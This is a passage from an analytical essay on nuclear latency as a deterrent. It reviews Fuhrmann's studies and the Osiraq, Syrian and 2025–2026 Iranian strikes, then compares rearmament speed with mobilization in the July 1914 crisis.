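The two studies that found a deterrent effect are not independent. The 2024 study used Fuhrmann and Tkach's data on latency and disputes, the same years, and nearly the same control variables. Its main addition on this point was to compare each pair of countries with itself over time, which removes fixed differences between pairs. The effect remained, but nobody has found it in a separate sample.

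The link between latency and starting disputes is more consistent, although it may reflect the kind of government that seeks latency more than the effect of latency itself. The 2024 study estimated that a personalist regime has about a 10 percent chance of pursuing latency, compared with 5 percent for other regimes. Personalist rulers also start more wars whether or not they have enrichment plants.

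### What restraint changes

For his book *Influence without Arms*, Fuhrmann expanded the list to about 250 plants in 33 countries and changed the method. In one test, he studied pairs of rivals from 1946 to 2010 and used their votes at the United Nations to measure how the similarity of their foreign policies changed after one of them became latent.

Fuhrmann used matching and weighting to make the comparison group resemble the latent cases before latency begins. He combined these with difference-in-differences, which compares how much each group changed afterward. Suppose two rivals' similarity score rises from 50 to 56 after one of them opens an enrichment plant, while the score for comparable rivals without a plant rises from 50 to 51. The estimated effect is 5 points, or 10 percent, because one point of the rise would probably have happened anyway. This method is much less vulnerable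 to lasting differences between countries, such as wealth or location. The estimate will be wrong if something else changed for the latent pairs at about the same time.

He also separated the programs of states that showed restraint from those of states racing for a bomb.

| | Restrained program | Racing for a bomb |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign policy similarity with the rival | Rises 8 to 12 percent, for at least six years | Falls 10 to 32 percent |
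| Disputes and crises | Fewer crises | Much less reliable deterrence |
| Rival's own weapons program | Less likely | Arms racing |
| Other effects | More American troops, eventually, if the state is a US ally | Significant risk of preventive attack |

The summary of the book's fifth chapter, *Reaping Rewards* (Fuhrmann 2024), lists fatal military disputes and international crises among the outcomes Fuhrmann tested with this kind of design. These are closer to what people want latency to prevent than votes at the United Nations are. Two governments can vote alike more often and still go to war, so the 8 to 12 percent is only indirect evidence that latency keeps the peace.

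The finding on rivals' weapons programs is the most relevant to arms races, because it suggests that being able to build weapons can discourage a rival from building them. *The Logic of Latent Nuclear Deterrence* describes an exception in which South Korea's restraint could do little to stop North Korea from testing a bomb in 2006, because North Korea was more worried about the United States.

However, a government whose relations with its rival are already improving has less reason to race for a bomb, so some of the better relations that Fuhrmann credits to restrained latency could have produced the restraint. Matching helps only if the improvement appeared in the data before the plant opened. Researchers also classify programs using documents and outcomes that rivals could not see at the time, and a rival's beliefs about a program may matter more than the program's actual aims.

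The earlier study by Fuhrmann and Tkach gives the restraint argument little support. In their model, a target's active weapons program had no significant effect on how often others started disputes with it. But they did not test whether a weapons program changes the effect of latency, which is the book's question.

Fuhrmann also examined what leaders in ten countries believed about nuclear latency. A secret 1978 Brazilian document described it as increasing the country's bargaining power, and Spanish officials in the 1980s thought Spain's latency deterred countries in North Africa. This shows that governments pursued latency partly for influence. It is weaker evidence that the strategy worked, since the best confirmation would come from officials in the countries that were supposedly deterred.

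### Why the studies disagree

The studies disagree partly because they define latency differently. Fuhrmann and Tkach counted any country with one working plant, and 40 percent of the plants on their list were laboratories. Fuhrmann's book divides countries more finely, according to a review by Sverre Lodgaard: 13 could make only gram quantities of fissile material, ten could make enough for at least one bomb but built none, and ten more built weapons. A laboratory that separated 10 grams of plutonium a month would need about 67 years to reach the IAEA's benchmark of 8 kilograms. Such a plant seems unlikely to frighten anyone, except as a sign of what the government might build next.

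Secret plants cause a similar problem. Of the 31 countries on the 2015 list, 21 built at least one plant in secret. A plant can't deter a government that doesn't know about it, so counting a country as latent while its plant was secret would make any real deterrent effect look smaller. A rival could also have started disputes during that time because its spies had found the plant.

The studies also count different disputes. The standard data set of militarized disputes includes incidents as minor as the brief Russian flight into Japanese airspace in 2006, which latency should not prevent under Fuhrmann's theory. The theory predicts the largest effect on serious attacks. Yet Fuhrmann and Tkach found a deterrent effect when they counted every threat and incident, and Mehta and Whitlark found none when they counted only violence. If both results were exactly right, latency would prevent minor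 disputes but not violent ones, which is the opposite of what the theory predicts.

A likelier explanation is that there are too few violent disputes to show an effect. Suppose researchers observe ten latent countries for 20 years each, and that without latency these countries would be the target of a violent dispute in 5 percent of those years, or 10 disputes in all. If latency cuts the number by 40 percent, researchers will see about 6, but chance alone would produce 6 or fewer about one time in eight. If they instead count all disputes, which would occur in 30 percent of the years without latency, the same effect cuts 60 disputes to 36, and chance would produce so few less than once in a thousand times. An effect of the same size can therefore be clear in one study and go undetected in another.

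Using pairs of countries makes the evidence look more plentiful than it is. A latent country with 150 possible challengers appears as a target 150 times a year, although it opened its plant only once. Fuhrmann and Tkach accounted for correlation within each pair over time, but not for correlation among pairs that share a target, so their estimate is probably less certain than the reported statistics suggest. Fuhrmann's book splits 33 countries' programs into restrained and unrestrained, which leaves even fewer cases in each group, so a handful of countries could account for much of the result.

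Governments also choose whether to become latent, often because they feel threatened. Fuhrmann lists several weapons programs that followed threats. China pushed for a bomb after the Taiwan Strait crisis of 1954–55, and India began work on nuclear explosives after its 1962 war with China. South Korea's program followed repeated attacks by the North, and Iran's began during its war with Iraq. Countries like these would have had more disputes than others even if they had not become latent, so simply comparing latent countries with the rest makes latency look more dangerous than it is.

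Other kinds of selection make latency look safer. Countries have taken an average of ten years to produce significant quantities of fissile material. If the danger that prompted the program passes in that time, the country will have fewer disputes once it is latent, even if its latency deterred nobody. Attacks also stop some programs before they reach latency. Israel destroyed a Syrian reactor in 2007, and a country stopped at that stage is not counted as latent unless it also has an enrichment or reprocessing plant. The statistics would then leave out some of the programs that provoked the most violence.

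American protection is another possible explanation for peace. Fuhrmann's *Does Latent Nuclear Deterrence Really Work?* (2026) names Germany, the Netherlands and Japan as particularly well placed to gain from latent deterrence, because they can make fissile material and few people suspect them of building a bomb. All three are American allies. The alliance variable in the 2015 data records only whether the two countries in a pair are allied, so it does not show that an attacker of Japan might have to fight the United States. The 2024 study partly corrected this by adding a measure of how closely each country's alliances resemble those of the United States.

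Fuhrmann's newer design compares changes over time, so an alliance that existed throughout should affect the results less. But he also found that latent allies eventually receive more American troops, and those troops might be what prevents later crises. If so, latency would still help the ally, but by worrying its protector rather than its enemies, and a state without a protector could not expect the same benefit.

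### From months or years to weeks

None of these studies measures how long a country would need to build an arsenal. They record whether it has a plant and, at most, whether its capacity is small or large. A country with only a laboratory and one as advanced as Japan may therefore both count as latent. No country in the data is known to have been weeks away from a whole arsenal. The data on conflict end between 2000 and 2010, before Iran came within about a week of having enough uranium for a bomb.

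Applying these findings to a state that could arm in weeks means guessing how a shorter breakout time changes the effect. Faster punishment should strengthen deterrence, but the state would also find it harder to convince others that it won't arm. Tristan Volpe, in work published by the Carnegie Endowment (2017), argues that states trying to extract concessions do best with a middling capacity, because others don't believe the threat to build a bomb if capacity is too low, or the promise to stop if it is too high. Fuhrmann is more optimistic about reassurance, since a state can still join treaties and avoid work on explosives.

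The inequality for deterrence by proliferation shows how these two effects compete. The punishment an attacker expects is proportional to

$$(p - q)\,\delta^{t}$$

with *p* and *q* again the chances that the state arms if attacked and if left alone, *t* the years it needs and *δ* the attacker's yearly discount factor. Let *p* be 0.8, *q* 0.1 and *δ* 0.9. Cutting *t* from two years to one month raises the result from 0.57 to 0.69. If the attacker's estimate of *q* rises at the same time, the gain shrinks, and it is gone once *q* reaches about 0.23. So if rivals went from thinking there was a one in ten chance that the state would arm unprovoked to thinking there was a one in four chance, the state would deter them less than it did when it needed two years.

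Speed could matter much more for deterrence by delayed attack, which depends on finishing a bomb before the war is lost. The statistical studies can't test this because their data include no war in which a latent state armed itself quickly enough to change the outcome.

A state with automated factories would find it harder to show that it was exercising restraint, so Fuhrmann's results for racing states may better predict how its rivals would react, even if it did not intend to arm.

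The findings are weakest as evidence about conventional weapons, which rivals fear less than a new nuclear arsenal. Fuhrmann's evidence on arms racing may apply better, since a government that sees its rival preparing to build missiles has a similar reason to build its own. *Almost nuclear* recommends studying degrees of latency. A data set with yearly estimates of each country's time to a usable weapon would show whether shorter times were associated with fewer or more disputes.

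## Attacks on nuclear programs, from Iraq in 1981 to Iran in 2025 and 2026

Critics of latent deterrence worry most about an attack on the plants. Because such attacks are rare, statistics on disputes provide little evidence about this risk, but each attack can be examined individually.

### How often states attack, and whom

Fuhrmann and the political scientist Sarah Kreps collected the known cases in which a state attacked another state's nuclear facilities or seriously considered doing so. In *The Logic of Latent Nuclear Deterrence*, Fuhrmann counts 18 cases between 1942 and 2000 in which governments seriously considered a preventive attack on nuclear plants.

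Most attacks by states on nuclear programs were part of wars already under way. Allied commandos and bombers hit a heavy water plant in occupied Norway during the Second World War, Iraq repeatedly bombed Iran's unfinished Bushehr power plant in the 1980s, and the United States bombed Iraqi nuclear sites in 1991. Fuhrmann and Kreps (2012), in *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities*, found only two peacetime strikes since 1941, Israel's attacks on Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007. They presumably treated American strikes on Iraqi sites in 1993 and 1998 as part of the Gulf War's aftermath.

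Governments have more often considered such attacks without carrying them out. Fuhrmann describes several cases in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*. Egypt had plans to destroy Israel's main nuclear site in 1967. President Kennedy's advisers discussed using tactical nuclear weapons or Taiwanese saboteurs against China's program. In the 1980s Indira Gandhi approved a raid on Pakistan's enrichment plant, but India called it off at the last minute.

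*Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (2010), a statistical study by Fuhrmann and Kreps, found that states were more likely to attack a nuclear program, or seriously consider attacking it, if they had a history of violent conflict with the country running it, if that country was highly autocratic, or if the two had opposed foreign policy interests. Every non-nuclear state that was attacked was undemocratic, although democracies such as Australia, Britain, France and India also considered or built nuclear weapons.

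An earlier version of the study, by Fuhrmann and Kreps (2009), found that the prospect of retaliation or international condemnation did not deter attackers. Yet these concerns seem to have mattered in some cases. Indian officials feared condemnation, and George W. Bush refused an Israeli request to bomb Syria's reactor because he expected "severe blowback". Such consequences may decide close cases without showing up in the statistics, since the governments willing to accept them are those that feel most threatened. The list also depends on leaks, memoirs and open archives, so it probably misses some raids that governments considered and kept secret.

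### Iraq and Syria

On June 7, 1981, eight Israeli aircraft destroyed a French-supplied reactor at Osiraq in Iraq before it started running. Many politicians have credited the raid with keeping Iraq from having a bomb by the 1991 Gulf War. Reiter, in *Preventive Attacks against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq*, argues that the raid achieved much less. Saddam Hussein wanted a bomb, but the reactor was poorly suited to making plutonium. The table shows four estimates of how much plutonium it could have made, and the last column converts them to weapons using the IAEA's benchmark of 8 kilograms each.

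| Source of estimate | Plutonium a year | Time to one weapon's worth |
|---|---|---|
| Israel | 8 kg | 1 year |
| France | 4 kg | 2 years |
| Iraq | 2 kg | 4 years |
| CIA | 1 kg | 8 years |

All these figures assume that Iraq evaded inspection. Making enough plutonium for one weapon would have required moving radioactive uranium rods in or out of the reactor pool some 1,200 times, with French technicians on site. It would also have used far more fuel than research would have, and France, which supplied the fuel, would probably have stopped deliveries.

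After the raid, Saddam put more resources into the weapons program and hid it. Harvard's Belfer Center warns that attacks can push a nuclear program underground and create a false sense of security abroad. Israel did gain one lasting benefit, because France refused to help Iraq's nuclear program afterward. Nobody can know how fast Iraq would have moved if Israel had not attacked, but the hidden program was harder to bomb. In 1991 American planners did not know where all the plants were, and some escaped the war undamaged.

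After invading Kuwait in August 1990, Iraq also began a crash effort to build one bomb by April 1991, using highly enriched reactor fuel that it held under IAEA safeguards. Allied bombing began in January and ended the effort. Iraq already had the fissile material, but it needed about eight months to build the bomb and had only five and a half before the bombing began. A state with a rearmament latency of four weeks would have finished in time.

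Syria's program was easier to stop. In September 2007 Israel bombed a reactor at al-Kibar that North Korea had helped build and that was not yet running. Israeli officials were confident that Syria had no other means of making bomb material. Few leaders condemned the strike. Syria bulldozed the remains, apparently to hide them from inspectors, and there is no public evidence that it tried again.

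### Iran's plants and the war of June 2025

Iran's program was much more advanced. The country had spent two decades building an enrichment industry, and some of its officials thought this would protect it from attack. Former president Akbar Hashemi Rafsanjani said in 2005 that once Iran had mastered the nuclear fuel cycle, "to dare to attack Iran would be foolhardy". After the United States left the 2015 nuclear deal in 2018, Iran enriched more uranium, and to higher levels. By the time of the strikes it had 440.9 kilograms enriched to 60 percent. Its estimated breakout time had fallen from about a year to probably less than a week, although a usable weapon was still perhaps a year away.

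Iran had also spread out its plants and put the one at Fordow about 300 feet under a mountain. Fuhrmann had argued that once a state has working enrichment or reprocessing plants, it may be too late to bomb them without unacceptable consequences, partly because an attack could scatter radioactive material. Israel attacked anyway on June 13, 2025. The United States joined nine days later and dropped 14 very large earth-penetrating bombs. Fear of contamination seems to protect reactors better than enrichment plants, which handle only weakly radioactive uranium.

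Reuters reported that the 12-day war destroyed or badly damaged every known Iranian enrichment plant except one at Isfahan that inspectors had never seen. But according to the Union of Concerned Scientists, a classified American assessment reportedly found that the bombing might have delayed an Iranian bomb by only a few months.

The delay could be that short because the bombs hit the centrifuges and probably missed the uranium. Nearly all the enrichment work had already gone into the 60 percent stock, so a single cascade, with less than 2 percent of Iran's prewar capacity, could finish enriching the material for one weapon in about 25 days. Iran could probably hide a plant of that size.

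Most of the stock is gas in cylinders about the size of scuba tanks. ynet's *Five months into US-Israeli strike campaign, Iran's nuclear program remains a threat* (2026) cites an estimate by the Institute for Science and International Security, an American research group, that 265 to 287 kilograms, enough for five weapons, are under the rubble at Isfahan and as much as 80 kilograms are at Fordow. The rest, at least 74 kilograms by subtraction, would be at Natanz. American intelligence agencies reportedly believe Iran can still reach the Isfahan material through a narrow opening, though the site is under constant surveillance.

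### The 2026 war and the loss of inspection

The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on February 28, 2026, starting a much broader war and killing the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. According to the Associated Press's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026), the opening strikes targeted Revolutionary Guard command posts, air defenses, missile and drone launch sites, and airfields. The attackers also bombed nuclear sites again. By early June there was a fragile ceasefire, with Iran holding the Strait of Hormuz and the United States blockading Iranian ports.

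Later that month the two governments signed a preliminary deal to end the war and began negotiating a permanent one. Iran pledged not to build a nuclear weapon, but Iran and the United States gave different accounts of whether inspectors would have access to Iran's nuclear sites, according to Al-Monitor's *UN says Iran nuclear pledge needs 'very strong' verification* (2026). The IAEA's head, Rafael Grossi, said Iran's stated intentions were not enough.

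IAEA inspectors had not visited any of the bombed sites since June 2025. ABC News' *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to implement its monitoring responsibilities* (2026) quotes the agency's admission that it could give no information on the "size, composition or whereabouts" of Iran's enriched uranium. The agency's guidelines call for monthly checks of such material, but by mid-November 2026 nobody had checked it for 17 months. The agency did not know exactly where the Isfahan enrichment plant was. Its inspectors had been due to visit on the day the 2025 war began. Since then, the only Iranian site they had inspected was the Bushehr power plant, which runs on Russian fuel.

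Coe and Vaynman's model would predict Iran's reasons for refusing. Iran told the IAEA in November that monitoring could not resume while the American president was threatening more attacks, and complained of an American reward of up to $20 million for information on its program. Days later a deputy foreign minister, Kazem Gharibabadi, said that inspectors would stay out of the damaged sites until the war had ended permanently. He suggested that the requests for access might be meant to find out how well American weapons had worked, according to Stephen N R in *Has Iran moved closer to a nuclear bomb*. Israel National News reported on November 19, in *Iran's enriched uranium raises alarm as Western powers demand inspections* (2026), that the United States, Britain, France and Germany had demanded that Iran restore access.

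Bombing lengthened Iran's rearmament time, *a*, but it probably also lengthened the detection delay, *d*, by ending inspections. A strike that sets a program back can therefore leave the attacker with less warning. Suppose Iran needed 52 weeks to build a weapon before the strikes and its rivals needed 8 weeks to notice and respond, which gave them 44 weeks of warning. If the strikes added 26 weeks to Iran's work but rivals then needed 40 weeks to notice and respond, the warning would fall to 38 weeks. These numbers are invented, and satellites and spies may well detect the work sooner.

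### Why Iran's capacity did not protect it

Iran's closeness to a bomb may have invited the attack. Schelling and Waltz would have expected this, because Iran had the capacity that worried its enemies but no weapon to deter them. Its nuclear plants were the main targets of the American bombing in 2025. But the plant at Natanz had been public knowledge since 2002, and Iran's breakout time had been about a week since 2022. Israel and the United States sabotaged the program during those years but did not bomb it until 2025.

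Before 2025, Iran's stock of 60 percent uranium grew from about one weapon's worth in mid-2022 to nine, and Israel badly weakened both Iran's air defenses and Hezbollah, Iran's strongest ally in the region. Iran and Israel also fired on each other directly for the first time in 2024. Fuhrmann and Kreps had thought an attack on Iran unlikely partly because the two countries had no history of open war, so an attack after the 2024 exchanges fits their statistics. The timing also suggests that Iran's missiles and allies had provided much of its deterrence, and that its nuclear capacity couldn't deter an attack alone.

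Fuhrmann's theory gives a different reason, that Iran failed to reassure its adversaries. In *U.S. Allies and Adversaries Are Attempting Nuclear Deterrence without Weapons*, published in April before the war, Fuhrmann (2025) wrote that Iran had the technology to build a bomb but that some American and Israeli officials believed it was determined to do so. That belief ruled out deterrence by proliferation and strengthened the case for a preventive attack.

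In August 2026, after the strikes, Fuhrmann still considered Germany, the Netherlands and Japan particularly well placed to succeed. All three have large plants that nobody has bombed, which counts against the idea that capacity alone invites attack. But they are also democracies and American allies, so they differ from Iran in much more than reassurance.

The Iranian case also shows how hard this theory is to test. By Fuhrmann's definition, a state is racing only if its leaders have firmly decided to build a bomb, and American intelligence judged that Iran's had not. So Iran was arguably showing restraint, and its enemies attacked because they doubted that the restraint was real or would last. The theory can't fail if researchers decide after every attack that the state's restraint was unconvincing. Fuhrmann's warning came before the attacks, which counts in the theory's favor, but records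 of what Israeli and American leaders believed in June 2025 would be much better evidence. It is also unclear what would have convinced those leaders. Iran accepted strict limits and close monitoring in a 2015 deal, which the United States abandoned three years later.

Fuhrmann was more hopeful in 2025 about deterrence by delayed attack, in which Iran would race to a bomb after the first strike. He thought Iran might find it easier than expected to persuade attackers that enough of its program would survive. Much of the uranium apparently did survive, but this did not deter a second war. The attackers may have thought that Iran could not finish a bomb while they controlled its skies, or that they could strike again if it tried. Inspectors had not seen the uranium for eight months when the second war began, so doubt about it did not protect Iran either. As of mid-November 2026, there was no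 verified evidence that Iran had used the absence of inspectors to move toward a bomb.

Some people conclude that Iran's mistake was to stop short of a weapon. North Korea, which the United States considered bombing in 1994, tested a bomb in 2006 and has not suffered such an attack. Nuclear weapons are not complete protection, since Egypt and Syria attacked a nuclear-armed Israel in 1973, but no state has carried out preventive strikes on a nuclear-armed rival's program comparable to those on Iran.

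This reading overlooks the difficulty of the last step. The work remaining after enrichment would have taken months or a year, with hostile intelligence services watching, and discovery would probably have brought the attack sooner. Iraq's crash effort failed at this stage. North Korea had artillery that could hit Seoul to deter an attack while it developed its weapons. If AI and automated workshops shortened the work after enrichment to a few weeks, a state like Iran could more plausibly finish before anyone responded. Its enemies would then have reason to attack earlier, when it had only the enrichment plants or the factories that could make them.

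The readings overlap, and one country's experience isn't enough to choose between them. Iran's capacity made it a target, but the timing of the attack fits better with its enemies' distrust and its weakened defenses. The lesson other governments take may matter more than which explanation is right. In November 2026 Mohammad Javad Larijani, a former adviser to Iran's supreme leader, said that Iran might enrich uranium to 90 percent for propulsion systems. His statement was not an official decision, but a government that had concluded it should have built a bomb might well start with such a plan.

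### From a few plants to thousands of factories

Israel could stop the Iraqi and Syrian reactors by hitting a single site each. Spreading a program across many sites makes this much harder. If an attacker has a 90 percent chance of finding and destroying each site, it eliminates a program with five sites about 59 percent of the time and one with 50 sites about 0.5 percent of the time. Destroying every site matters for nuclear weapons because one surviving enrichment plant may be enough for a bomb.

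Dispersal protects conventional production less. An attacker that destroyed 45 of 50 missile factories would cut output to a tenth, so a state that could have rearmed in three weeks would need about 30 weeks. The surviving factories would need more than three years to regain the old level of output if industry doubled every year, but about six months if it doubled every eight weeks.

Such an attack would also take many missiles. If each factory took four Tomahawks to destroy, the 1,000 or more that the United States fired at Iran in 2026 would be enough for about 250 factories. An attacker would therefore look for something that all the factories needed. The Allies did this in Norway, where they attacked a heavy water plant that they believed was the chokepoint of Germany's nuclear program. A 1943 raid that dropped hundreds of bombs set production back by only a few months, so they kept attacking,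 and in 1944 saboteurs sank the ferry carrying the remaining heavy water and equipment to Germany. For automated industry, the equivalent might be chip plants, magnet factories or power stations.

Civilian status would offer factories little protection from attack. France supplied the Osiraq reactor for peaceful use, and it was under IAEA safeguards when Israel destroyed it. West German companies were building Bushehr to generate electricity when Iraq bombed it. A government frightened enough to bomb a safeguarded reactor might also bomb a tractor factory that could make missiles, although it would have far more trouble deciding which factories posed a threat.

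The counterpart to Iran's uranium would be stores of motors, chips and guidance units, along with the files that tell machines how to assemble them. An attacker that wrecked the factories might miss these stores, which are smaller and easier to hide, and a country that kept them would need only some working assembly lines to start again. As in the bargaining models, the attacker would be left with raiding repeatedly or toppling the government. The United States and Israel struck Iran again after eight months, and the second war began with an attack on the country's leaders and armed forces as well as its weapons. That war had aims besides the nuclear program, so it doesn't prove that failed strikes on plants lead to wider wars.

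## Mobilization speed in the July 1914 crisis

In July 1914, Europe's generals warned that a single day's delay in mobilizing could lose a war. Skeptics of virtual arsenals cite that crisis as an example of how a race to rearm might go. States that attacked nuclear programs, by contrast, were trying to prevent a danger still months or years away.

On June 28, 1914, an assassin from a secret pan-Serb group killed Archduke Franz Ferdinand, heir to the Austro-Hungarian throne. Austria-Hungary wanted to punish Serbia, whose head of military intelligence had helped the plot, and Germany promised its support. Russia backed Serbia, and France was Russia's ally. By August 4, Germany was at war with Russia, France, and Britain.

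### Why days mattered

European armies kept only part of their strength in uniform. To mobilize, a government called up trained reservists, equipped them and sent the whole force to the border by train. This could multiply an army's strength within about two weeks. According to paulham's *War by train timetable*, German planners calculated that they would need 20,800 trains to move about two million men, 118,000 horses and 400,000 tonnes of supplies. France would need 10,000 trains. Staff officers planned these movements in advance, and governments could not easily change them once the trains were running.

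Germany could mobilize faster than France and much faster than Russia, which had longer distances to cover and fewer railways. Germany's war plan, which Field Marshal Alfred von Schlieffen had drafted in 1905 and 1906, relied on that difference. Most of the German army would go west through Belgium, defeat France, and then travel east by train before Russia was ready.

Suppose that Russia needed 42 days to get its army into position, Germany needed 14, and defeating France would take Germany another 28. These round numbers are only illustrative, but they show how little slack there was in a plan to defeat France before Russia was ready. If Russia started four days before Germany, Germany would have only 24 days for a 28-day campaign. Russia would still finish mobilizing long after Germany, but its head start would shorten the time in which Germany could fight one enemy at a time.

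The plan also required German troops to take the Belgian fortress of Liège, which controlled a vital railway junction, with its tunnels and bridges intact. They could do this only by surprise, before the Belgians fortified the gaps between the forts. Russia could mobilize and then wait behind its border, but Germany had to invade Belgium almost as soon as it mobilized.

### From the ultimatum to the invasion of Belgium

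The clock times and most of the detection details in this table come from Stephen Van Evera (1984), a political scientist who studied what the leaders and generals of 1914 believed.

| Date | What governments did | What their rivals knew |
|---|---|---|
| July 23 | Austria-Hungary gives Serbia 48 hours to accept its demands | Other governments learn the terms the next day |
| July 24–25 | Russian ministers decide to support Serbia. Secret orders to prepare for mobilization go out from 4 p.m. on the 25th. France starts its own preliminary measures. | The French ambassador tells Paris that Russia is preparing secretly |
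| July 26 | Russia's measures begin, and France expands its own | First reports of the Russian measures reach Berlin early in the day |
| July 27 | Russia warns that it will mobilize if Austria-Hungary invades Serbia | At 4 p.m. German intelligence concludes that Russian preparations have begun |
| July 28 | Austria-Hungary declares war on Serbia | Germany has still missed most of the French measures. A delayed dispatch convinces the French commander, Joseph Joffre, that Germany has been preparing for a week. |
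| July 29 | Russia mobilizes against Austria-Hungary only. Germany takes preliminary measures. | Both announce these steps, but Russia's foreign minister falsely denies any preparations against Germany |
| July 30 | At 3 a.m. Germany's chancellor urges Austria-Hungary to negotiate. At 6 p.m. Russia orders general mobilization. | Rumors reach Berlin late that night |
| July 31 | At 1 p.m. Germany orders preliminary mobilization, then sends ultimatums to Russia and France | Berlin had reliable confirmation of Russia's order at 11:45 a.m. |
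| August 1 | France and Germany order general mobilization. Germany declares war on Russia. | Both orders are public |
| August 2–3 | Germany demands passage through Belgium and declares war on France | Belgium refuses, but has not properly prepared Liège |
| August 4 | German troops enter Belgium, and Britain declares war on Germany | |

Van Evera finds that governments usually saw signs of a rival's secret measures within 6 to 18 hours and decided how to respond within a day or two. He estimates that a country could gain at most two to four days by mobilizing first.

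Leaders in July 1914 thought rivals could mobilize in secret more easily than they actually could. Sergei Sazonov, Russia's foreign minister, believed that Germany could quietly call up much of its army by sending reservists personal notices. Russian officers remembered that Austria-Hungary had mobilized in Galicia in 1912 without their noticing. Sazonov also seems to have thought that Russia could hide its own general mobilization, but officials put up red posters calling for reservists, and the German ambassador brought one to the foreign ministry. Russia's fear that its rivals would mobilize in secret, and its hope of doing the same, probably both encouraged it to order mobilization early.

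### The race of days

Many leaders said that mobilizing second would be disastrous. Joffre told his government that France would lose ten to twelve miles of territory for each day it delayed calling up reservists. Russia's agriculture minister warned of "certain catastrophe". Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, the German chancellor, feared for East Prussia and other eastern provinces.

These statements are not fully reliable. Generals who wanted ministers to sign a mobilization order had a reason to exaggerate the danger of waiting. Joffre and Sazonov also wrote their memoirs after a catastrophic war, when each had an interest in showing that the other side's preparations had forced him to act.

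German leaders feared mobilizing second less than Russian and French leaders did. Erich von Falkenhayn, the Prussian war minister, thought Germany could start two or three days after Russia and still finish sooner, though at other times he wanted to go first. German officials mostly doubted that anyone could mobilize in secret. Bethmann waited for Russia to order general mobilization so that Russia would look like the aggressor, even though the war ministry was angry about the lost day. Surprise mattered to Germany mainly for the attack on Liège.

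### The window of years

Germany's greater fear was the army Russia would have in three years. Russia had been weak after losing its 1904–05 war with Japan, but good harvests then filled its treasury. Stevenson (2016), in *Land armaments in Europe, 1866-1914*, traces the rearmament that followed. A reorganization in 1910 sped up mobilization. In 1913 France and Russia agreed on new railways that would carry Russian troops to the front up to 30 percent faster by 1917–18. On July 7, 1914, the Russian legislature gave final approval to the "Great Programme", which would enlarge the peacetime army by 40 percent over four years.

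Russia's new railways alone threatened the German plan more than a secret start did. In the earlier example, a four-day head start left Germany 24 days to defeat France. If Russia cut its 42-day mobilization by 30 percent, Germany would have about 15. Fifteen days is the worst case for Germany, because the new railways would speed up the journey to the front but not the call-up of reservists. Belgium was also strengthening its garrison at Liège.

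Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the German General Staff, told the foreign secretary in May 1914 that Germany was still a match for its enemies but would not be in two or three years. Chancellor Bethmann Hollweg later admitted that "in a certain sense it was a preventive war". France had just lengthened military service, which temporarily filled its army with new recruits. Germany could probably have afforded to compete, since it was spending only about 3.5 percent of its national income on its armed forces. But its last army law had needed a one-off wealth tax and Socialist votes, and another would have been hard to pass.

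Germany's long-term fear of Russian rearmament best explains why it encouraged Austria-Hungary early in July and accepted the risk of a wider war. The race to mobilize then left little time for diplomacy in the last days of the crisis. Without that race, the powers might have had another week to find terms.

The two fears also reinforced each other. Russia's preparations in late July could persuade German leaders that Russia was hostile and would be more dangerous once it grew stronger, and that it was better to fight at once. Unlike a government that fears only being second, one that has decided on preventive war has good reason to want its rival to mobilize first, as Germany wanted Russia to, because the public will then see the war as defensive.

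### What historians dispute

The historian A. J. P. Taylor called the First World War a "war by timetable". *Russian War Guilt*, in the Claremont Review of Books, describes his school of thought, which held that railway schedules took the choice for war away from political leaders. This view appealed to many people because it suggested that nobody had wanted the war.

Van Evera argues more cautiously that the war was preemptive "in some modest measure" and that a "cult of the offensive" was a main cause. A few days' head start could matter only if armies could turn it into a decisive victory, but machine guns, trenches and barbed wire favored defenders. If leaders had known this, they could have let a rival mobilize first. Van Evera applies the same argument to longer-term shifts in power, since Russian growth was frightening only if a larger Russian army could easily conquer Germany.

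In *New Light on 1914?* (Jervis, Trachtenberg and colleagues, 2017), a collection of essays debating the origins of the war, Marc Trachtenberg argues against blaming the mobilization timetables. He contends that leaders understood the danger of military preparations and chose them anyway. Russia would not have tried to hide its measures of July 24–25 if it had thought them harmless, and a 1912 Russian document had recommended using clever diplomacy to calm the enemy's fears while the army prepared.

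Trachtenberg accepts that Russia's general mobilization cut short a diplomatic effort that might have succeeded. But he points out that Russian military measures had also started that effort, because Germany had assumed that Russia was bluffing and Bethmann pressed Austria-Hungary to compromise only after hearing of Russia's partial mobilization. Diplomats in every capital had also failed to work out a compromise that would satisfy Austria-Hungary while respecting Serbia's independence.

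The crisis of 1912–13 is strong evidence against the claim that railway schedules made war unavoidable. During the First Balkan War, Russia kept about 350,000 conscripts in uniform past their normal discharge, and by early 1913 nearly three quarters of a million extra men were under arms across Europe. The powers had railways and reserve systems similar to those of 1914, but they did not go to war. *The Great Train Race* (Mitchell 1992) similarly finds that railways quickened the competition between France and Germany but did not lead directly to war.

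The German historian Fritz Fischer argued in the 1960s that Germany deliberately caused the war. He claimed that its leaders decided on war in December 1912, expected an easy victory and used the assassination as their opportunity. Nearly all historians have since abandoned the claim about 1912, and in 1988 Fischer denied having made it. Germany also did little to prepare its economy for a long war, and in 1905 Moltke had predicted that a war with France alone would be long and exhausting.

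Much of the disagreement is now about whether Germany's motives were unusual. Trachtenberg cites French evidence of similar thinking. General Castelnau, the French army's second-ranking officer, wrote on July 30 that France would never find a better strategic occasion. In early August, President Poincaré worried that American mediation might succeed and leave Germany as strong as before. In the same collection, the political scientist Dale Copeland replies that France and Russia would have preferred peace, and mobilized only because they thought war was days away. He argues that Germany preferred a continental war to a small war against Serbia. The historian Stephen Schuker adds that in France and Russia the talk of preventive war came mostly from soldiers with little political power. His point applies better to Castelnau, a general, than to Poincaré, who was president.

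Keir Lieber's *The New History of World War I and What It Means* (2007) goes further than Trachtenberg in rejecting the idea that the war was an accident. Lieber argues that German leaders started the war to dominate Europe, knew that it would probably be long, and did not attack out of fear that their enemies would move first. He also argues that they had no bold plan for quick victory of the kind usually attributed to Schlieffen. This fits Bethmann's willingness to let Russia mobilize first. It is harder to reconcile with Moltke's demands for haste, or with a German report that the General Staff expected to defeat France within four weeks. Lieber's argument also concerns Germany, while the evidence for a mobilization race measured in days is strongest for Russia and France.

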